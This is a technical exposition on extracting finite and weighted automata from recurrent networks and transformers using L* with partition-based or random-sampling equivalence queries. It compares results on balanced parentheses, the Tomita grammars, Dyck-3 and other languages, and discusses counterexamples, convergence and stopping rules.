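The simplest way to look for counterexamples is to test random words, which requires only the network's yes-or-no answers and no partition of its hidden states. Weiss and colleagues compared random sampling with their own search on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, to find out whether the search justified its added complexity.

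### Balanced parentheses

The alphabet has 28 symbols, the letters a to z and the two parentheses. A word belongs to the language if its parentheses match, wherever the other symbols fall. The language is not regular, because a finite automaton cannot count an unlimited number of open parentheses. But for any fixed depth of nesting, some finite automaton correctly classifies all words up to that depth. The word () has depth 1, and (()) has depth 2.

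Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on about 44,700 words nested up to 11 levels deep. Both networks classified every training word correctly. They then ran L* on each network twice, once with the partition search and once with a random sampler, with a limit of 400 seconds per run. At each equivalence query, the sampler tried up to 1,000 words of one letter, then up to 1,000 of two letters, and so on until it found a counterexample. It chose every letter with equal probability. Both methods could also check two supplied words, the empty word and a single closing parenthesis.

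| | GRU, search | GRU, sampling | LSTM, search | LSTM, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 10 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Seconds to find each | 1.1 to 10.7 | 0.4 and 32.6 | 1.4 to 14.0 | 1.5, 57.5 and 231.5 |
| Greatest depth learned | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement with the network on its training words | 99.98% | 87.12% | 99.98% | 94.19% |

On the LSTM, the search returned )), then (()), then ((())), and so on up to nine nested pairs. After the first counterexample, each hypothesis was correct to some depth and the next counterexample went one level deeper. Finding all nine counterexamples took 47 seconds. L* used most of the remaining time to update its table, and the time limit expired before it could build a hypothesis from the ninth.

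Weiss and colleagues do not say which kind of conflict produced these words, but partition conflicts would explain the pattern. Suppose the hypothesis is correct to depth 1, so the word (( takes it to a rejecting state that it never leaves. One parenthesis is open after (() and also after a single opening parenthesis, so the network's states after these two words are probably similar and may share a cell. The hypothesis, however, is in a different state after each word. The suffix that separates those two states is one closing parenthesis, so the program tests () and (()). The network accepts both, but the hypothesis rejects (()), so that word is a counterexample.

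The same steps work at any depth. If the hypothesis is correct to depth n, the search needs n + 1 opening parentheses and one closing parenthesis to reach the conflict, and the separating suffix supplies the other n closing parentheses. No other letters are needed, which is consistent with the list of counterexamples the search found. The random sampler's words contained many other letters. For example, its third counterexample for the LSTM was ((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew.

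### Why random words are rarely nested

The sampler can refute a hypothesis that is correct to depth 1 only by drawing a balanced word of depth 2 or more, assuming the network classifies short words correctly. The shortest is (()), one of 28⁴ = 614,656 four-letter words. The odds are better for longer words because they can have other letters between the parentheses. About 1 in 4,500 ten-letter words is balanced with a depth of at least 2. The sampler's second counterexample for the LSTM, tg(gu()uh), has ten letters.

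Each further level of nesting is much harder to reach. The sampler's third counterexample has 24 letters, and about 1 in 13,000 words of that length is balanced and at least three levels deep. A word of depth 8 needs at least 16 parentheses, and only one of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible orders of 16 parentheses has that depth. Since one letter in 14 is a parenthesis on average, a random word would need about 224 letters to contain 16 of them.

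Muškardin points to a related weakness of random testing in automata with sink states, which the automaton can never leave. In the language of balanced parentheses, for example, half of all random words that contain a parenthesis have a closing one first. Such a word is unbalanced whatever letters follow.

Uniform sampling is therefore a weak baseline for this language, and the training set would have been a better source of test words. The automaton that L* learned from the GRU with random sampling disagreed with the network on 12.88% of the training words, or nearly 5,800 of them. Each of these was a counterexample, so checking the training set would have refuted the automaton immediately. This check requires access to the training data, and it could not have found any words that the network misclassifies, because the network classified all its training words correctly.

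The search reached depth 8 on only two networks, with one run on each. On the network that Muškardin trained on the same language, the search accepted a hypothesis that probably handled only two levels.

### Where random sampling is enough

The seven Tomita grammars are languages over {0, 1}:

1. words containing only 1s
2. the word 10 repeated any number of times
3. words in which no odd-length run of 1s comes before an odd-length run of 0s
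4. words without 000
5. words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s
6. words in which the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by 3
7. a run of 0s, then of 1s, then of 0s, then of 1s, where any run may be empty

Using only random sampling, with up to 1,000 words per query, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars. Sampling also succeeded on many of their randomly generated languages. It took about 10 seconds per Tomita grammar, while the partition search took less than one second, because the sampler has to test many words before accepting a hypothesis.

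Random words work well here because the alphabet is small and the errors are common. For the fourth grammar, L* first proposes an automaton that accepts every word, and about half of all ten-letter words are counterexamples because they contain 000.

Even in the runs that used the partition search, random words supplied the first counterexample for the third, fourth and seventh grammars. These are the three grammars that accept the empty word, 0 and 1, so L*'s first hypothesis for each has a single state. With only one cell, the partition search cannot refute these hypotheses.

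Sampling can also come with a statistical guarantee, which the partition search lacks. In a method that Mayr and Yovine proposed in 2018, the equivalence query with number t tests

n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + t ln 2)

random words. If the hypothesis is wrong about more than a share ε of words, the chance that all n tests miss the error is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is no more than e^(−εn), which equals δ/2ᵗ. Adding up these chances over all queries gives at most δ. With ε and δ both set to 1%, the first query needs 530 words and the tenth needs 1,154.

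The guarantee applies only to words from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose an automaton handles balanced parentheses to depth 2 and the test words are uniformly random words of 24 letters. If the network is correct on such words, the automaton is wrong about roughly 1 in 13,000 of them. A sampler with ε = 1% would almost certainly accept the automaton, and the guarantee would hold, even though the automaton is wrong about every word with deeper nesting.

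Random sampling can also be used on networks that have no recurrent state to partition. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) use the same formula to learn from transformers. They sample trees in which each opening bracket is a node with two branches, one for the bracket's contents and one for what follows.

Sampling can miss the same errors as the partition search. Muškardin reports that on the third Tomita grammar, sampling with this formula stopped at the same five-state automaton, and tests guided by the hypothesis then found a counterexample to it. L*'s next two hypotheses had 60 and 350 states.

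### Short and long counterexamples on Dyck-3

Weiss and colleagues also tried sampling words from the network's own distribution, which avoids the problem of rare nesting. They used Dyck-3, the language of balanced words with three kinds of bracket, and added the neutral letters a, b and c, making nine symbols. The network was a GRU with two layers of 50 units, trained on 50,000 correct words to predict the next symbol. They turned it into an acceptor that rejected a word if the network gave a probability below 1% to any symbol in the word or to the word ending where it did.

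With the partition search, L* received 32 counterexamples in 400 seconds, and none took more than 3 seconds to find. The first five were `()`, `{}`, `[}`, `(())` and `({})`. The third was a mismatched pair that L* had to learn to reject. Each of the other early counterexamples added a new nesting pattern. After 128 seconds, the 24th hypothesis had 26 states and handled many patterns up to depth 3. It accepted `{([])}()`, for example, but still rejected `({()})`.

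The next counterexample was `[([])]`, which is balanced and which the network correctly accepted, but the next hypothesis had 47 states. To fit the new word into its table, L* had to query the network on many related words, and the network classified some of them wrongly. For instance, it accepts `[([a]])`, which closes both square brackets before the round one. The network seems to go wrong at the `a`, which should have no effect on the brackets. L* built each earlier hypothesis in less than 10 seconds, but the 47-state one took 68 seconds and later ones took 15 to 35.

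For comparison, Weiss and colleagues answered equivalence queries for the same network using only words sampled from it. They chose each symbol with the probability the network gave it, up to a length of 100. Most of the nesting in these words arose because the network had learned to predict balanced words. In under a second, the sampler found a counterexample of 57 symbols with four levels of nesting. L* spent the rest of the 400 seconds processing it and never reached a second equivalence query.

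Such a word slows L* down simply because it is long. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) notes that L*'s running time is polynomial in the size of the automaton and the total length of the counterexamples. Each prefix becomes a row with nine one-symbol extensions, so the 57-symbol word can add 513 new words to the table, compared with 36 for `(())`.

Weiss and colleagues suspect that the word's content mattered more than its length. The word combined many nesting patterns, so it may have exposed L* to many of the network's irregularities at the start. With the partition search, L* had already built a sequence of useful small automata before it encountered those irregularities.

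Limiting the samples to 10 symbols solved the speed problem. L* received 23 counterexamples in 400 seconds, each found in under 6 seconds. But the final automaton made errors that the network did not. For example, it accepted three closing square brackets followed by a closing brace, which the network rejects.

The sampling distribution probably explains this. The network gives low probabilities to the symbols that make it reject a word, so a sampler that follows those probabilities seldom produces such words. The sampler therefore finds words that the hypothesis wrongly rejects more easily than words that the hypothesis wrongly accepts. The network rejected only three of the 23 counterexamples, and all three ended with an unclosed bracket. None contained a mismatched pair like `[}`, which was the partition search's third counterexample.

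### Words that the network gets wrong

Some counterexamples reveal mistakes by the network itself. The ninth counterexample from the GRU trained on balanced parentheses was a deeply nested, unbalanced word containing the letter v, and the network accepted it. The random sampler found no such word.

Weiss and colleagues found simpler mistakes in an LSTM trained on email addresses. A valid address has a name, an @, a domain name, and an ending such as .com or .net. The printed definition requires the name to start with a letter, although the paper lists 0@m.com as valid. The network had classified all 40,000 training words and all 2,000 test words correctly. In 1.6 seconds, the search found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @. The network also accepted 2hs.net and 5x.nem.

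In 400 seconds, the random sampler found no counterexample for this network other than the supplied word 0@m.com. The alphabet has 38 letters, so only about one random word in two million ends in .net.

Another LSTM was trained to recognise words containing one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to 5, with the letters a to z allowed anywhere. It also scored perfectly on its 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words. L* received the supplied word 12345 and one counterexample from the search, 512345. After 9.5 seconds it proposed exactly the automaton for the intended language.

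After another 85 seconds, the search rejected the hypothesis by returning aca11, which the network accepts although the word has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Later counterexamples, such as blw11 and hu11, also consisted of a few letters followed by 11. The network accepted some of these words and rejected others. When the 400 seconds ran out, the hypothesis had 118 states, although seven are enough for the intended language. It agreed with the network on every training word and on at least 99.9% of random words of each length tested. Weiss and colleagues report no random-sampling run on this network, so it is unclear whether sampling would have found the same errors.

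### Whose error a counterexample reveals

When the network and the hypothesis disagree on a word, exactly one of them agrees with the intended language, since there are only two labels. If the hypothesis is wrong, the counterexample moves L* closer to the intended language. If the network is wrong, L* has to change the hypothesis to reproduce the network's mistake.

When L* proposed the correct automaton for the counting language, any counterexample had to be a word that the network misclassified. Later counterexamples could be words that either the network or the proposed automaton misclassified. After the counterexample aca11, L* proposed automata that accepted too many similar words, and the search returned some that the network correctly rejected, such as dnm11.

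The table counts both kinds, excluding the supplied words, for three networks with perfect training and test scores. The third is a GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on simple JSON lists.

| Network | Counterexamples found | Network wrong | Hypothesis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Counting | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| JSON lists | 13 | 8 | 5 |

The network misclassified just under half of the 34 counterexamples. A person who knows the intended language has to check each one to tell whether the network got it wrong.

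The list can also leave out mistakes that L* has already copied, because a word is no longer a counterexample once the hypothesis and the network both misclassify it. In the Dyck-3 run, Weiss and colleagues found the network's mistake with the letter a by inspecting the 47-state hypothesis. If the intended language has a known DFA, a program can find such mistakes by comparing that DFA with the extracted automaton and running the network on the words where they differ.

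*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) looks for the network's mistakes more directly, using L* to search for a word that the network accepts but a given automaton forbids. In the paper's experiments, this found misclassified words faster than either random sampling or extracting an automaton first and then checking it. Loops in the hypothesis often yielded a family of misclassified words.

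Finding many counterexamples does not show that errors are common. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry in a competition to extract simple models from neural networks. For one network, the team extracted an automaton with 18 states that was wrong about only 0.0002% of the words in a hidden test set (one in 500,000). Stronger testing found many counterexamples, and using them to refine the automaton made it much larger.

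## What happens when the extraction does not converge

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* restates the guarantee that if all the answers to L*'s queries agree with one regular language, L* ends after polynomially many steps with the minimal DFA for that language. Extraction from a network has no such guarantee, because the network's language may not be regular or may need an automaton too large to build. The partition search may also run forever within a single equivalence query.

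An extraction can fail to finish in three ways. The program may keep splitting cells without finding a counterexample or accepting the hypothesis. The search may keep finding counterexamples, so the hypothesis keeps growing. Or L* may take so long to fill its table after a counterexample that it never reaches the next query.

These problems are rare when the language is small and the network has learned it well. Marzouk ran Weiss and colleagues' program on networks trained on the first, fourth and seventh Tomita grammars, and extraction took under 7 seconds on average for every architecture and hidden size. Most extractions from Weiss and colleagues' 180 networks also finished within the 30-second limit.

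The main exception was networks that had learned imperfectly. For the ten targets with ten states, extractions from LSTMs with a hidden size of 50 averaged 31 seconds, so most of them must have reached the time limit. The extracted automata averaged 68 states. LSTMs with a hidden size of 500 learned the same ten targets perfectly, and their extractions averaged 16 seconds and returned automata with ten states. The slow extractions were therefore due to what the smaller networks had learned, not to the target languages.

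### Splitting without end

The papers do not prove that an equivalence query must end, and a query may never end even when the hypothesis is correct. A hypothetical network illustrates this. Its alphabet has one letter, a, and its state is a single number that starts at 1. Each a multiplies the state by −0.4, and the network accepts a word if the final state is positive, so it accepts exactly the words of even length. L* has already proposed the correct DFA, which has two states, "even" and "odd".

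The search starts with one cell. Each time the program splits a cell, that cell contains only one earlier network state, so an SVM and a hyperplane would both put the boundary halfway between that state and the new one.

| Arriving word | Network state | Earlier state in the same cell | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| aa | 0.16 | −0.4 | −0.12 |
| aaa | −0.064 | 0.16 | 0.048 |
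| aaaa | 0.0256 | −0.064 | −0.0192 |

Each new word reaches the same cell as the word before it but a different hypothesis state. The hypothesis classifies both words correctly, so the program splits the cell. The network's states approach 0 from alternating sides, and this repeats after every letter. With exact arithmetic, the query never ends. A computer that stores the state in 32 bits would round it to 0 after a little over 100 letters. The network would then reject all longer words, and the hypothesis would no longer be correct.

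This network is contractive, meaning each update brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor. Marzouk suggests that a contractive network treats all prefixes as equivalent once it has read enough further letters, which holds if the states settle away from the classifier's boundary. Here the states converge on the boundary, and words of odd and even length never become equivalent.

### A condition under which splitting must end

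The following argument does not come from the published papers. It applies to the search for a single hypothesis, when the program resolves each partition conflict with a midpoint hyperplane between two network states, h₁ and h₂. It assumes that all network states lie in a bounded region, as they do in a GRU, and that network states belonging to different hypothesis states are always at least some fixed distance Δ > 0 apart.

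1. Cover the region with finitely many balls, each less than Δ/2 across. Let N be the number of balls.
2. At a partition conflict, h₁ and h₂ are at least Δ apart, so each is at least Δ/2 from the hyperplane halfway between them. Choose a ball that contains h₁ and a ball that contains h₂. Each is less than Δ/2 across, so the hyperplane cuts neither, and the two balls are on opposite sides.
3. Later splits can only divide the two new cells further. No cell that results can contain points from both balls, so no later split inside these cells can separate the same pair of balls.
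4. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of balls, so no path through the decision tree can contain more than that many splits. A binary tree of limited depth has finitely many nodes, so the splitting must end.

Once it does, the search either finds a counterexample or accepts the hypothesis, because each pass handles a finite number of queue entries.

The bound is far from tight. In the earlier one-letter network, which cycles through the states 0, 1 and 0.7, the smallest distance between states is 0.3. Seven intervals of equal width cover the range from 0 to 1, and each is narrower than 0.15. They form 21 pairs, so a path can have at most 21 splits, but the search needed only two in total. For a network with 50 coordinates between −1 and 1 and a gap of 1, covering the region would take more than 10⁵⁷ balls, so the argument proves that splitting ends but not that it ends in a practical amount of time.

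A gap exists if the network is never close to undecided. Suppose that every network state it reaches is at least a distance μ from the classifier's boundary, and that reading one letter multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, where L is at least 1. The program splits a cell only if the network gives h₁ and h₂ different labels after the separating suffix. The two states are then on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary, so they are at least 2μ apart. For a hypothesis with m states, the shortest separating suffix has at most m − 2 letters. Before reading it, the states must therefore have been at least

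2μ / L^(m − 2)

apart. In the three-state cycle, μ is 0.3 and L is 7/3, which gives a gap of at least 0.257, close to the true value of 0.3. Marzouk proves that for a simple ReLU network, L is at most the square root of the sum of the squared recurrent weights. If L is greater than 1, the guaranteed gap shrinks exponentially as the hypothesis grows.

The argument gives no bound without a gap, and the network that multiplies its state by −0.4 has none, because its states come arbitrarily close to the classifier's boundary and to each other. The argument also does not cover every kind of split. An SVM's boundary need not run halfway between two states. Wickramasinghe and colleagues sometimes split between a wrongly labelled state and the mean of the other states in its cell, two points that can be arbitrarily close.

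### Rules for giving up

In practice, programs use stopping rules. Weiss and colleagues limit the time or the number of cells. Wickramasinghe and colleagues, who test words in order of length, end an extraction in any of these cases:

- The program has made more than 10 refinements without finding a counterexample.
- It has found no new counterexample, and the words it is testing are more than five letters longer than the last one.
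- Ten seconds have passed.

The time limit ended 18 of the 27 LSTM extractions and 20 of the 27 GRU extractions. The other 16 produced automata that agreed with their networks on 100% of the test words, to two decimals. At least some of these runs did not test every word on the list. For the first Tomita grammar, the LSTM extraction ended 0.15 seconds after its last refinement or counterexample. For the second grammar, with an LSTM of the same size, the program was still testing words 9.5 seconds after its last one.

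Wickramasinghe and colleagues argue that the early rules did no harm, because further counterexamples are unlikely after so much searching has found none. The 16 runs support this for the languages tested, but the rules could fail on others. If the last counterexample has three letters, the program never tests a word of more than eight letters, so it misses any error that appears only in longer words. The limit of 10 refinements may also be too low after a large change in the hypothesis, because an abstraction needs at least as many cells as the hypothesis has states. One counterexample in the Dyck-3 extraction added 21 states.

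The time limit caused errors. The two LSTM extractions that failed were still making progress near the limit, with their last changes at 9.98 and 9.79 seconds. In most other runs that reached the limit, the last change came much earlier.

### When counterexamples keep coming

Each counterexample makes L* add at least one state. If the network's language has a minimal DFA with n states, L* can therefore receive at most n − 1 counterexamples. If the language is not regular, there is no such limit, and a search that never missed an error would keep finding counterexamples forever.

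Weiss and colleagues tried this with the language aⁿbⁿ, whose words consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Like balanced parentheses, it is not regular. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 50 units to predict the next symbol in 5,000 words from the language, averaging 50 letters each. They then turned it into an acceptor as they did with the Dyck-3 network, but with a probability threshold of 10% instead of 1%.

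Successive hypotheses recognized the language up to larger values of n, reaching n = 20 before the 400-second limit. The search found each counterexample in under 5 seconds. L* took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build its last three hypotheses and had spent 53 seconds on the next when time ran out.

The extracted automata were fairly small. A minimal DFA that accepts aⁿbⁿ up to n = 20 and rejects everything else has 42 states: 21 to count the a's, 20 to count the b's still needed, and one for words that can no longer be correct. The training words averaged 25 a's, so the network had probably learned the pattern beyond n = 20. The extraction stopped because L* took too long, but with more time there would have been new counterexamples for as long as the network kept counting correctly.

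A network trained on a regular language can cause the same problem if it has learned something more complicated. Weiss and colleagues report that some extractions would take a long time and yield automata with more than 30,000 states.

### How much more time helps

To see what longer extractions achieve, Weiss and colleagues used the 40 poorly trained networks described earlier, whose target DFAs had 10 states and 10-letter alphabets. The networks were ten LSTMs and ten GRUs at each of the hidden sizes 50 and 100. They ran five extractions per network, 200 in total, each starting from scratch.

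The table gives the averages for the ten LSTMs with a hidden size of 50. Accuracy means agreement with the network on ten-letter words.

| Time limit | Counterexamples | States in the hypothesis | Accuracy of the hypothesis | Accuracy of the abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 5.9 | 116 | 84% | 66% |
| 100 s | 6.8 | 178 | 86% | 66% |
| 200 s | 7.5 | 300 | 86% | 66% |
| 500 s | 8.0 | 466 | 88% | 65% |
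| 1,000 s | 9.1 | 810 | 89% | 65% |

When the extraction ran 20 times as long, the hypotheses became seven times as large and their accuracy rose by five percentage points. The other networks followed the same pattern. For GRUs with a hidden size of 100, the hypotheses grew from 141 to 780 states and their accuracy rose from 76% to 81%.

L* spent most of the time in these extractions filling its table. In every extraction with a 1,000-second limit, at least one hypothesis took more than 314 seconds to build. With a 50-second limit, at least one took more than 10 seconds. The search found counterexamples without difficulty. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, so ten of them would use about 15 of the 1,000 seconds. The extractions made only about 5 to 11 splits after the first refinement, so endless splitting did not keep them from converging.

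The size of the table explains much of this. A hypothesis with 810 states needs at least 810 prefixes as rows. L* also needs labels for each prefix followed by each of the ten letters, so the table covers at least 8,101 words. Distinguishing 810 prefixes takes at least 10 suffixes, because 9 suffixes allow only 512 combinations of labels. The table therefore has more than 81,000 entries, and each additional suffix requires at least 8,101 new labels. L* may add many suffixes before the table is consistent and it can propose another hypothesis.

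Weiss and colleagues contrast this with the partition search, whose running time grows only linearly with the number of cells. Splitting cells faster, for example with a hyperplane, would therefore have made little difference to these extractions.

### Which automaton to return

When time runs out, Weiss and colleagues return the last hypothesis. They could instead return the abstraction, which is also a complete automaton, but the experiment supports their choice. Across all the groups and time limits, the hypotheses agreed with the networks on 76% to 89% of ten-letter words, while the abstractions agreed on 61% to 68%. The abstractions also hardly improved with more time.

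Weiss and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method looks for a counterexample before it considers a split, so most disagreements may improve the hypothesis without changing the partition. L* also compares prefixes by their labels after many suffixes, while the abstraction records only a cell's own label and its transitions on single letters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A version that split cells first might produce better abstractions, but Weiss and colleagues did not test one.

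If time runs out while L* is filling its table, the returned hypothesis is certainly wrong, because the program already has a counterexample to it. It may still be a good approximation. For the LSTM trained on email addresses, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after 178 seconds. The search found a counterexample in 4.4 seconds, and L* spent the rest of the 400-second limit trying to build the next automaton. The 134-state automaton did little better than chance on the network's training words. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned.

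An earlier hypothesis can also be more useful than the last. For the counting network, Weiss and colleagues ended with a 118-state automaton, although L* had earlier proposed the intended seven-state one. Someone who wants to know what the network was meant to learn would prefer the smaller automaton. A program that saves every hypothesis lets its user choose. Yellin and Weiss, in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2021), infer a grammar from the whole sequence of hypotheses, so they do not need the extraction to converge.

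### A faster learner

Weiss and colleagues propose replacing L* with TTT, a learner that Isberner, Howar and Steffen introduced in 2014. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes how it works. TTT uses a tree instead of L*'s table. Each leaf is a hypothesis state, stored with one word that leads to it, and each internal node holds a suffix. To find where a transition leads, TTT appends the transition's letter to the current state's word. Starting at the root, it queries the label of the resulting word followed by the node's suffix, takes the matching branch, and repeats until it reaches a leaf.

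TTT can use many fewer queries than L* because it tests only the suffixes on one path through its tree, while L* tests every suffix for every row. In a tree with 810 leaves, a path has about 10 suffixes if the tree is balanced, but can have 809 in the worst case, where the tree is a chain.

TTT also handles long counterexamples differently from L*, which adds every prefix as a row. TTT searches the word for a single point where the hypothesis goes wrong, splits the corresponding leaf, and then searches for a shorter suffix to keep in the tree. A 57-letter counterexample, like the one that stalled L* on Dyck-3, would therefore not add 57 rows.

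Nobody appears to have published a test of TTT with the partition search. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used a more efficient form of L*, which adds one prefix and one suffix from each counterexample, but did not compare it with Angluin's version. A different learner would also have to produce minimal hypotheses, because the search requires them.

A faster learner would build more hypotheses in the same time, but not smaller ones, because an automaton that reproduces all the network's irregularities needs the same number of states whichever algorithm finds it.

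### Tolerating the network's mistakes

Another possibility is to treat the irregularities as noise and learn the simpler language beneath them. Weiss and colleagues leave this to future work. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues studied a related question without neural networks in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023). They generated random DFAs with 20 to 60 states, added errors to the DFAs' answers, and tested whether the learned DFA was closer to the original than the noisy version was. They used Kearns and Vazirani's variant of L* and answered equivalence queries with random words.

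The learner worked well when errors were rare and random. When the noise reversed the labels of 0.1% of words, the learned automaton differed from the original on only 0.006% of words. With 0.25% reversed, it differed on 0.33%, slightly more than the noisy version did. With 1% reversed, it differed on 12.6%.

The learner failed when the errors followed a rule. In one experiment, each letter had a numerical value, and the noisy version also accepted any word whose values summed to zero or less. No matter how few words this affected, the learned automaton was on average further from the original than the noisy version was, because the learner was also fitting the errors.

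Ye and colleagues name recurrent networks as a subject for future work, and their results give limited reason for optimism. A network's mistakes often follow patterns. For example, the counting network accepts some words made of a few letters followed by 11. The partition search also uses the network's hidden states to look for disagreements, so it may find rare mistakes that random words would miss. Both the patterns and the search method could make the mistakes harder to ignore.

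It would be easy to try Ye and colleagues' technique of saving the hypothesis every ten rounds and returning the smallest one that almost agrees with the last. When the noise was low enough for their learner to work well, this reduced the automaton's size by about a third and hardly changed its accuracy. Because noisy languages are rarely regular, they stop the learner after 250 rounds, by which point its distance from the original DFA had levelled off in preliminary tests. That limit would not suit Weiss and colleagues' extractions, which can add many states per counterexample. The variant that Ye and colleagues used adds one state per round, whereas the LSTM extractions in the time-limit experiment added hundreds of states between 50 and 1,000 seconds with about three more counterexamples.

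### Accepting small errors and training for longer

An extraction can also end sooner if it does not have to match the network exactly. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, aim for an only approximately correct automaton. Their random tests, unlike the partition search, can tolerate a few rare errors. Ye and colleagues point out that even this kind of learner may never stop on a language that is not regular, so they limit the number of rounds.

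Longer training might prevent the problem. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports that automata were unstable when training stopped after five consecutive epochs (passes through the training data) with perfect validation accuracy, and more stable when training continued for longer. Those automata were extracted by clustering, so the result may not carry over to L*. But Weiss and colleagues stopped training their networks on the Tomita grammars and random DFAs after only three such epochs. Van Rossem and Saxe also found that equivalent states merge after a network has fitted its training data, which suggests that longer training could help. Neither Weiss and colleagues nor Wickramasinghe and colleagues report repeating their extractions on the same networks after further training, which would test this directly.

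## Uses of the method on other models and automata

The partition search needs only a recurrent network's start state, its update function g and its classifier f. Researchers have adapted the search to models that lack one of these, and to targets other than finite automata.

### Language models as acceptors

After a word w, a language model gives a probability to each possible next symbol and to the word ending there, but it does not accept or reject w. As with the Dyck-3 and aⁿbⁿ networks, Weiss and colleagues turn it into an acceptor that rejects a word if any of its symbols, or its ending, has a probability below a threshold t.

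To fit this rule to the search, they add an artificial rejecting state, v, and define a new classifier and update function:

- f′(h) accepts if the model, in state h, gives the ending a probability of at least t.
- g′(h, σ) is v if the model, in state h, gives σ a probability below t, or if h is already v. Otherwise it is g(h, σ).

The vector v must be one the network can never reach. For a GRU or an LSTM, a vector of 2s works, because some coordinates of the network's state always lie between −1 and 1. The program must itself label v as rejecting, since the model's output there is meaningless. The partition's cells and the conflict tests stay the same.

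A simpler rule would accept every word whose total probability reaches t. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, decided against this rule because the total probability falls as words get longer. The probabilities of all words add up to at most 1, so a threshold of 1% could accept at most 100 words.

The symbol-by-symbol rule needs a carefully chosen threshold. If a model assigns 10% probability to each of ten continuations, a threshold of 11% rejects them all. If the threshold is too low, the acceptor accepts symbols that are mistakes according to the model's probabilities. The extracted automaton therefore depends on both the model and the threshold. The rule's advantage is that the network can train on correct words alone.

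### Transformers

A transformer has no recurrent state. It uses attention to draw on earlier positions in the sequence when it processes each symbol. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) partitions the vector that the transformer computes just before its output layer. This vector determines the label, so it can replace the hidden state when the search calls f. There is no equivalent of g, so the program must run the transformer on a longer word to find its vector.

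The cells and the conflict tests also work on a transformer, but two words that need different states could lead to the same vector, which never happens in a recurrent network. A transformer's final vector determines only its current output, so two words could share that vector and still get different labels after the same suffix. No boundary could then separate them. Counterexamples are still genuine, because the program checks each one on the transformer itself.

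Such a failure is unlikely in Adriaensen and Maene's main experiment. Their transformers had to output the target automaton's state after every symbol, so the final vector had to distinguish the states. The extracted automata were Moore machines, which generalize DFAs by allowing more than two possible state labels. L* needs little change to learn them because its table can hold any set of labels.

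The method was tested on 21 small one-layer transformers, three for each of seven languages over {0, 1}, trained on sequences of 32 symbols. Each extraction used d = 10, was given every three-letter word as a possible counterexample, and had a 30-second limit. In 19 of the 21 runs, the search accepted exactly the target machine within 0.3 seconds. The other two reached the time limit.

An extraction can recover the target language without accurately describing the transformer, as happened with Parity, the language of words with an odd number of 1s. On sequences of 100 symbols, the three Parity transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and they were right at only 46% of the last ten positions. Two of the three extractions still accepted the correct Parity machine. The search had explored short words, on which the transformers were right, and accepted a machine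 that does not match their behaviour on long ones.

Extraction was more informative about transformers trained only on accepted words. For the language of words containing only 1s, none of the three extractions returned the target, but the extracted machines matched the transformers at every position tested. The machines lacked the rejecting state that a 0 should lead to. No training word reached this state, so the transformers had not learned it.

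Adriaensen and Maene contrast their approach with that of Zhang, Wei and Sun, who first train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then run the original method on that network. This restores a true update function, but the partition then divides the recurrent network's states rather than the transformer's, and any error in the imitation can end up in the automaton.

### Weighted automata

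A weighted automaton can approximate a network that outputs a number, such as the strength of the sentiment in a review. The automaton has an initial vector, a final vector β, and a matrix for each letter. Multiplying the initial vector by the matrices for a word's letters, in order, gives the automaton's configuration, a vector with one number per state. The word's weight is the dot product of the configuration and β. For example, if the configuration is (50, −14, 7) and β is (0, −1, 1), the weight is 14 + 7 = 21.

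In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) learn weighted automata with a weighted version of L*, whose table holds numbers. Instead of a partition, they use a function p that predicts the hypothesis's configuration from the network's hidden state, and they fit p by regression on the words already searched. For a DFA, the configuration has a 1 for the current state and 0s elsewhere, so p would assign each hidden state to a hypothesis state, much as a partition does.

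Since a weighted automaton can have infinitely many configurations, neighbourhoods replace the cells. Two configurations x and y are close if

Σ βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² < e²/m,

where m is the number of states and e is the error tolerance, which was 0.05 in the experiments. Close configurations always give outputs that differ by less than e. The other parts of the search change as follows:

- A word is a counterexample if the network's output and the hypothesis's output differ by at least e.
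- The search stops extending a word when more than M of the words searched have predicted configurations close to that word's.
- The search does not go in order of length. It favours extensions of words whose predicted configurations are far from all the others.
- A conflict occurs when a new word's predicted configuration is close to that of an earlier word for which the prediction was wrong. The program then refits p to all the words searched.

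Refitting can change the prediction for every network state, whereas splitting a cell affects only that cell. A conflict also no longer produces extra words to test, because there is no separating suffix. The search may never end, so Okudono and colleagues also accept the hypothesis once the next word is longer than any in the training data.

To test the method, they trained LSTMs to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and outputs between 0 and 1. They compared their search with one that tries words in order of length, up to a fixed number of words beyond the last counterexample. The table gives averages over eight combinations of alphabet size and number of states, for networks trained on uniformly random words.

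| Search | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, M = 2 | 5.45 | 6,625 s |
| Regression, M = 5 | 4.40 | 6,394 s |
| In order of length, 500 words | 15.9 | 1,778 s |
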